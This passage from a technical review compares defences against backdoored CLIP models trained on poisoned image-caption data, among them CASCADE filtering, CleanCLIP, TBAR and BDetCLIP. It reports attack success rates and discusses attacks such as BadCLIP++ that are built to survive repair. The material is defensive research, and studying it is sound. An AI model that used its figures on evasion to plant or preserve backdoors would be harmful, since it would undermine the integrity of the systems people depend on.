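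p = (1 + number of the 100 captions at least as strange as this one) / 101

CASCADE accepts the pair as clean if p is no greater than a limit the defender chooses. With a limit of 0.05, it accepts a caption only if at most four of the 100 are as strange, because 5/101 is just under 0.05.

This is a form of conformal prediction, which turns such rankings into error limits. If a poisoned caption comes from the same source as the 100, it is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking. It therefore has a less than 5% chance of landing among the five strangest and passing as clean. This guarantee limits how many poisoned pairs the test misses, but not how many clean pairs it rejects.

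The argument assumes that the 100 captions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change the probabilities. This is not strictly true, because the 100 are the most extreme pairs from the first stage rather than a random sample of the poison. In the tests, 2% to 8% of them were also clean. Chen and colleagues call the assumption idealised. The guarantee also doesn't cover poisoned pairs that the first stage accepted.

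Even if the 5% limit holds, it may be too high to prevent a backdoor. The main tests poisoned 0.5% of 3 million pairs, or about 15,000, and 5% of those is 750. Carlini and Terzis needed only 300 poisoned pairs for a working backdoor. The measured results are therefore better evidence for CASCADE than the theorem is.

Across nine attacks, CASCADE had to reject an average of 5.79% of the clean pairs to catch all the poisoned ones, compared with 7.85% for DAO. For the ordinary patch, DAO rejected fewer clean pairs than CASCADE (2.06% compared with 3.54%). Training on the pairs that CASCADE accepted reduced the average attack success rate from 80.37% to 0.12%, while DAO reduced it to 3.71%. Accuracy with CASCADE was 58.17%, compared with 59.69% after training on clean data. Models trained from scratch on this dataset are less than 20% accurate, so the researchers presumably started from a pretrained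 CLIP model.

CASCADE added 12 minutes to training on four RTX 4090 processors. It needs trained encoders and a captioning model that the defender can trust, but no clean dataset or knowledge of the attack. The lowest poisoning rate tested was 0.3%. A patch attack can succeed at 0.01%, and at that rate the first stage might have difficulty finding 100 reference captions that are nearly all poisoned. Chen and colleagues designed attacks specifically against CASCADE, and the most successful worked 11% of the time after filtering.

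### CleanCLIP trains images and captions separately

Someone who has only the trained encoder can try to remove a backdoor by training it further on clean pairs. With CLIP's ordinary loss, this does very little because none of the clean images contains the trigger, so the training doesn't directly correct the false link between the trigger and the target caption.

Bansal and colleagues therefore added a second loss that treats each kind of data on its own:

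loss = λ₁ · L(images with captions) + λ₂ · L(images with altered images, captions with altered captions)

The first part is CLIP's usual loss. The second matches each image to an altered copy of itself, as SimCLR does, and each caption to a reworded copy. The λs weight the two parts, and both λs are 1 in the main experiment.

The second loss never compares images with captions, so it does not preserve the false link. It trains the image encoder to group images by what they show, and the resulting weight changes weaken both the false link and the true links between images and captions. The first loss maintains the true links, because clean pairs contain them but not the false one.

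In a test that used a faint overlaid picture as the trigger, an image and its triggered copy had an average similarity of about 0.80 in a clean encoder. The similarity was 0.19 in the poisoned encoder, and CleanCLIP raised it to about 0.72, close to the clean level.

The main experiment used CLIP models trained on 3 million pairs from Conceptual Captions, 1,500 of them poisoned, with "banana" as the target. The models were then trained further on 100,000 clean pairs from the same collection. The table shows zero-shot attack success rates, as well as accuracy for the patch model.

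| Further training | Accuracy | Patch | Overlaid picture | Warping | Patch, captions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.06% | 99.94% | 99.45% | 99.17% | 83.58% |
| CLIP's loss only | 18.49% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 70.12% |
| Separate losses only | 13.05% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.9% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 18.10% | 10.46% | 9.8% | 0.1% | 11.08% |

The two middle rows support the explanation. CLIP's loss alone preserved accuracy but left the backdoor in place, while the separate losses removed the backdoor but cut accuracy by almost a third. Combining them is a compromise, and the trigger patch still works one time in ten, which is a serious weakness. Giving the separate losses eight times the weight reduced that rate to 7.7%.

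Training on the poisoned data with both losses from the start did not replace the repair, since three of the four triggers still succeeded at least 88% of the time.

CleanCLIP doesn't require knowledge of the trigger or target, and its ten passes over 100,000 pairs process about half a percent as many pairs as the original training. Its main requirement is clean data. With 10,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the patch still worked 53% of the time. When the clean pairs came from COCO, the patch worked 29.31% of the time and accuracy fell to about 15%, so the clean data must also resemble the original training set.

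Bansal and colleagues got even better results by training the image encoder further on 50,000 labelled ImageNet pictures, after which no trigger succeeded more than 0.2% of the time. A company that adapts the whole encoder to its own task might therefore remove such a backdoor unknowingly, but training only a linear probe would leave it in place. Further training may not remove backdoors that an attacker installs by retraining the encoder, since BadVision's backdoor survived further training on clean images.

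### What the repair does to a stronger model

These test models were poor classifiers to begin with. Bansal and colleagues also backdoored OpenAI's ResNet-50 version of CLIP and repaired it with 250,000 clean pairs. The attack's success rate fell from 94.6% to 17%, and the model's accuracy fell from 58.4% to 57%.

Other teams that used CleanCLIP on strong models found that it cost more accuracy. The table shows their results for a patch.

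| Tested by | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | 58.4% | 57.0% | 94.6% | 17% |
| Xun and colleagues | 59.3% | 52.6% | 91.3% | 1.9% |
| *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* | 61.7% | 51.4% | 84.5% | 4.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | 58.7% | 53.7% | 100% | 17.1% |

Although the teams used different settings, the last two columns suggest a trade-off, since the two lowest attack success rates after repair came with the largest losses of accuracy. CleanCLIP users can expect to lose one to ten percentage points of accuracy.

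The second row comes from *CleanerCLIP* (Xun, Liang and colleagues, 2024), which extends the method. For a small sample of captions in each pass, it creates a shortened version that keeps the meaning and another in which an adjective, verb or noun is replaced at random. Training moves the image towards the first version and away from the second, so the model has to learn what the caption describes. This reduced the patch's success rate to 0.45%, with the same accuracy as CleanCLIP, but the overlaid picture's success rate fell only from 13.29% to 12.84%. The experiments used 500,000 clean pairs and covered only triggers in images, and Xun and colleagues note that they don't know how well CleanerCLIP would work against text triggers.

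Newer repairs try to find the trigger first. *InverTune* reconstructs it from the model and adjusts the parts of the network that respond to it. It doesn't need to know the attack's target or have the poisoned data. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, it reduced the average success rate over nine attacks to 0.46%, compared with 19.74% for CleanCLIP, and left accuracy slightly higher.

### Subtracting the backdoor from the weights

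*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (October 2025) presents a repair called TBAR that first makes the backdoor stronger. The defender trains the backdoored model a little further on nothing but triggered images with the attacker's captions. The resulting change in the weights shows in which direction the backdoor lies, and the defender then moves the original weights the opposite way:

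direction = weights after the extra training − backdoored weights

repaired weights = backdoored weights − α · direction

If the extra training raises one weight from 0.50 to 0.52, the direction for that weight is 0.02. With α at 3, the weight's repaired value is 0.44. The defender chooses α by testing several values on a small validation set.

Subtracting the direction that controls the backdoor can work only if that direction has little effect on how the model handles ordinary images. The researchers tested this by splitting the weight changes of backdoored models into a backdoor part and a remainder. Adding one part hardly changed how the model handled the other part's images, over a wide range of strengths.

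In its basic form, TBAR requires the defender to know the trigger and the target, because the defender has to make 1,500 triggered pairs. If the trigger is unknown, the defender can reconstruct a patch with DECREE, add it to clean images and write captions for the ImageNet class the model then predicts. The table gives accuracy followed by attack success rate for CLIP with a ViT-B/32 image encoder.

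| Model | Patch | Overlaid noise | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 61.7% / 84.5% | 61.4% / 99.7% | 61.3% / 93.1% |
| CleanCLIP, 100,000 clean pairs | 51.4% / 4.1% | 51.0% / 0.1% | 51.1% / 0.0% |
| TBAR, trigger known | 59.3% / 0.4% | 60.5% / 0.1% | 60.1% / 0.1% |
| TBAR, trigger from DECREE | 60.3% / 0.3% | 55.6% / 0.9% | 56.9% / 0.6% |

TBAR preserved more accuracy than CleanCLIP in every case. DECREE's reconstructed patch was useful even against triggers that cover the whole image, although the repair then lowered accuracy by four to six points. The real trigger could still be active after the reconstructed patch stopped working, so the researchers had to keep increasing α until accuracy fell to a limit they had set in advance. On the larger ViT-L/14, where they allowed only a 2% relative loss of accuracy, the real patch still worked 15.28% of the time.

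A simpler repair uses the same triggered pairs but trains the model directly to get them wrong. This matched TBAR after one or two passes, but further training often damaged the model. When the pairs used DECREE's patch, the overlaid-noise attack still succeeded 76.4% of the time after the repair.

A direction found in one model can also repair another. The researchers took the direction for a patch trigger from an ImageNet classifier and subtracted it from a scene classifier backdoored with the same trigger but a different target. The attack's success rate fell from 91.2% to 1.0%. They also report rates below 5% after repairing models built on DINO, an encoder trained on images alone. The main experiments all used poisoned training data, so they don't show whether TBAR can remove a backdoor that BadEncoder installed.

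### Checking images while the model is in use

A user who can't change the model can still check the images it receives. *BDetCLIP* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024) does this by rewording the class descriptions. For each class, a language model writes several accurate descriptions, covering details such as shape and colour. It also writes a random sentence about something else, which the method adds to the class name. For a goldfish, the result might be "A photo of a goldfish" followed by a sentence about a sunny city street.

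The method then compares the image with both texts for every class and adds up the differences:

sensitivity = Σ [ cos(image, accurate descriptions) − cos(image, class name with random sentence) ]

An ordinary image responds to the change because its embedding reflects details that the descriptions mention. The embedding of a triggered image mostly reflects the trigger, which has none of those details, so the sum is small. BDetCLIP flags any image whose sum falls below a threshold.

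On ImageNet, the average area under the ROC curve was between 0.946 and 0.975 for three target classes. Checking 50,000 images took just over three minutes, compared with more than four hours for STRIP and more than ten hours for TeCo, an older method that applies many distortions to each image. The defender needs the class names, a language model and access to the embeddings, but not the weights or any training data.

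As with scans of whole encoders, most alarms would be false if attacks were rare. At an AUROC of 0.95, an average of 500 in every 10,000 clean images are rated more suspicious than a given triggered image. The check also needs the text encoder, so it can't protect a system built on an image-only encoder.

### Attacks designed to survive repair

BadCLIP, a 2024 attack on CLIP, is much harder to remove than the triggers above. The table gives its success rate after each defence, as reported by Chen and colleagues.

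| Defence | BadCLIP's success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 98.85% |
| CleanCLIP | 89.60% |
| CleanerCLIP | 17.85% |
| Filtering with DAO | 11.62% |
| InverTune | 0.49% |
| CASCADE | 0.26% |

The CleanerCLIP figure is probably not an independent measurement, because it and five others in the comparison match those of Xun and colleagues to two decimal places. TBAR reduced BadCLIP's success rate on ViT-L/14 from 99.97% to 0.14% when the researchers knew the trigger. They couldn't run the version for unknown triggers, because DECREE doesn't detect BadCLIP. BDetCLIP's area under the curve was only 0.694 on a BadCLIP model, but rose to 0.909 after the model was treated with CleanCLIP, so combining two imperfect defences can help.

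The successor, *BadCLIP++* (February 2026), reports a success rate above 99.90% under nineteen defences, while lowering accuracy by less than 0.8 points. Its poisoning rate of 0.3% is high for a web-scale dataset, and its threat model includes attackers who control the training. Filtering the victim's data does not stop such attackers. The CASCADE tests six months later included BadCLIP but not BadCLIP++. The most recent defence proposed for these models is *GARD* (November 2026).
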